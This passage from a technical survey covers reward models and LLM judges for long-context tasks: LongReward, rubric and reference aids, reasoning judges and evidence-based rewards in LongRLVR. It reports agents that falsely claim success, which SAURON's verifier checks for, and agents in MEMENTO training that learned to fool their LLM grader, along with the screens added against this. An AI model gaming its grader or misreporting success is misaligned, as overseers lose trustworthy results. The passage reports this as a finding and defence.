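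Checking statements one at a time works well for local facts, such as a notice period. It works less well for a claim like "the contract has no penalty clause", because five passages can't confirm that the rest of the contract doesn't contain one.

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to train language models with DPO, and compared the results with training on the short-context reward model's preferences. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers on long-document tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 55.0 to 56.2 with the short-context reward model and to 59.9 with LongReward. GLM-4-9B's score rose from 56.6 to 59.9 with the short-context reward model and to 62.1 with LongReward. So a reward model that did not use the documents still helped, whereas the short-context judges in Tang and colleagues' training experiment did not help.

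The models trained with LongReward wrote about 50% more facts per answer, and the documents supported a slightly larger share of them. The average number of unsupported facts per answer still rose, from about 1.8 to 2.3 for Llama and from 1.6 to 1.8 for GLM. The method also needs dozens of LLM calls per question.

More recent work follows the same idea but lets the judge look for evidence. *OpenReward* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a reward model to retrieve evidence with tools before it judges a long, knowledge-heavy response. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes SAURON, a system for checking the work of AI agents. The evidence for these checks is spread across the agent's report, its action log and the state of the software it used. An investigator gathers evidence and makes claims about it, and a separate verifier compares each claim with the original source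 and returns rejected claims with a reason. This process protects against agents that falsely report success, but checking a long log thoroughly can take a lot of compute.

*SoLoPO* (2025) applies the short-to-long idea to training the language model itself. It trains on preferences with short inputs and adds a term that pushes the implied reward for a good answer to be the same whether the input is short or long. One could apply the same term to a classifier, since adding irrelevant pages to a contract shouldn't change the score of a correct answer.

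### References and rubrics

An aid can also show the judge what a good response looks like. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues gave judges a reference answer or comparable material, a rubric listing the criteria, or both. The table shows mean accuracy across the eight judge configurations.

| Task | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text research reports | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
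| Formatted research reports | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Surveys, ranked by structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Surveys, ranked by content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative texts | 58% | 58% | n/a | n/a |
| Worked answers, correct or not | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

Giving the judge references raises overall mean accuracy from 53% to 59%, but about three quarters of that gain comes from the worked-answer tasks, where the judge can skip the reasoning and just compare the final answer with the correct one. On the other tasks with references, accuracy rises by about two points on average but falls on survey content and medical reviews.

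Rubrics help most on research reports, perhaps partly because scoring several criteria produces fewer ties, which the benchmark usually counts as errors. Much of GPT-4o-mini's low score on these reports was probably due to ties, and with a rubric its score on the plain-text reports rose from 38% to 69%. A rubric can also direct attention to the wrong qualities, which may be why it lowers accuracy on survey content by nine points.

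Using both aids together works slightly worse than using references alone, perhaps because the longer prompts exceed some models' context windows. With both aids, GPT-5.2's accuracy on survey structure falls to 15%. This is far below what guessing would achieve, so missing verdicts are a likely cause.

In tests on short material too, reference answers raised accuracy on checkable questions and lowered it on open-ended ones. When Subramanian gave decision models a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.6% to 88.0% for Kev-4B and from 82.3% to 91.4% for Jev 1.14. On RewardBench 2, where many questions have no single right answer, Jev 1.14's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 75.4%. Kev-4B's accuracy on the benchmark's focus domain fell from 93% to 70%, because an answer can differ from the reference and still address the question.

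References also make a strong model's reasoning cheaper to use. Choosing among 16 responses with one GPT-5.6 reference and 16 calls to Jev cost half a cent per question, about a sixteenth of the cost of having GPT-5.6 reason about every response. The two approaches were about equally accurate on questions with a single answer.

Generic and question-specific checklists, which resemble rubrics, mainly helped weaker decision models. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, Kev-4B gained nine points, while the strongest models did not improve significantly.

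### Reasoning before the verdict

Most evidence that judges benefit from reasoning comes from short material. In *Think-RM*, Hong et al. (2025) trained generative reward models to write long chains of reasoning. They report gains of more than 10% on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench and 12% on mathematics in RM-Bench. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports clear advantages in accuracy and robustness, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helps on Chinese legal tasks.

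Other results suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. In a case analysis, *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helps when a judge must verify steps, as in mathematics and code, but adds little when the better answer is obvious. It can hurt if the judge considers irrelevant issues. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges on tasks with images, also found larger gains on checkable reasoning than on open-ended responses. Smaller models benefited more than larger ones.

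For long inputs, the best comparison is Subramanian's test of GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. On JudgeBench, reasoning raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1%. On the long pairs from Long-RewardBench, the difference was only 1.4 points, well within chance. Perhaps those pairs are hard mainly because the model must find the relevant passage, which GPT-5.6 can already do as it reads. Errors in the benchmark's labels would also limit the gain.

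Chen and colleagues found that thinking mode lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on long responses, from 54.6% to 49.8% without rubrics or references. The surveys account for the entire drop. Accuracy on them fell by 18 points for structure and 16 for content, while average accuracy on the other five tasks barely changed. Four surveys fill about 115,000 tokens of a window of about 128,000, which leaves little room for reasoning. The judge may therefore have run out of space on the surveys, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning makes it a worse judge of long documents.

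Reasoning is also slow. In Subramanian's tests, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. This delay matters in reinforcement learning, which can require millions of verdicts.

### Rewarding the right evidence

If a question has a checkable answer, developers can reward the language model for answering correctly instead of using a preference model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On long inputs, RLVR does little to teach the model to find the relevant parts of the text.

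Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, explain why. They divide a document into numbered chunks and have the model list the chunks it needs before it answers. With a reward for the final answer alone, the learning signal for selecting a particular necessary chunk is at most

p(1 − p) × δ × P(the other evidence is in place),

where p is the probability that the model selects the chunk and δ is the most that the chunk can add to the expected reward. Suppose an answer needs four chunks, the model selects each with probability 0.1 independently, and only the full set earns a reward of 1. The other three are all in place 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, so the signal is 0.09 × 0.001 = 0.00009. If the model also earned 0.25 for each correct chunk, that would add 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225, which is 250 times as much.

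In practice, they measure how well the selected chunks match the known evidence with an F-score,

F = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

Precision is the share of selected chunks that are correct, and recall is the share of correct chunks that the model selected. This version gives more weight to recall, because missing one piece of evidence can ruin an answer. The total reward is

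answer reward + 0.1 × F + 0.9 × answer reward × F.

If two chunks matter and the model selects both plus an irrelevant one, F is 0.91. A correct answer then earns 1.91 and a wrong one 0.09, so most of the credit for selecting good evidence depends on answering correctly. Selecting all 64 chunks of a document would lower F to 0.14.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Answer reward only | With evidence reward |
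|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RULER-QA | 62.8 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongBench v2 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | RULER-QA | 65.0 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | LongBench v2 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | RULER-QA | 75.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |

Adding the evidence reward to the answer reward raises scores by 12 to 16 points on RULER-QA, a synthetic test, and by 4 to 7 points on the more realistic LongBench v2. Each comparison uses the same training questions, so the gains don't come from different data. Both rewards matter. With the answer reward alone, the model soon stopped getting better at finding evidence, and with the evidence reward alone, its benchmark results improved at first and then declined.

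This method needs questions with known evidence, which are rare. The researchers had Qwen3-235B write questions, answers and evidence for long documents. They kept the best example from each document if it was rated above 9 out of 10, which left 46,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 after training on the best-rated examples and 34.8 after training on the worst-rated.

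Related methods reward other parts of the process. *LongR* (2026) uses a small fixed model to estimate how useful the selected context is. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) also rewards the model for turning the evidence into a compact summary before it reasons.

A checkable reward can replace a preference model when software can compare the answer with a known one, as with the notice period in a contract. Many useful questions can't be checked this way. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reused LongRLVR's data but discarded the examples whose answers couldn't be converted into the short, unambiguous form its method required. A report on the history of a port can't be reduced to such an answer, but a developer could still check individual dates and use a preference model to judge the report's organisation and style.

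Agents can sometimes exploit grading even when the correct answer is known. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to manage long contexts, used an LLM to judge whether final answers were correct, and in early runs the agents frequently learned to fool it. The developers added a screen that rejects answers with hedging, ambiguity, special tokens or excessive length before the judge grades them. They also used a different judge for the final evaluation, so that tricks learned against the training judge wouldn't inflate the results.
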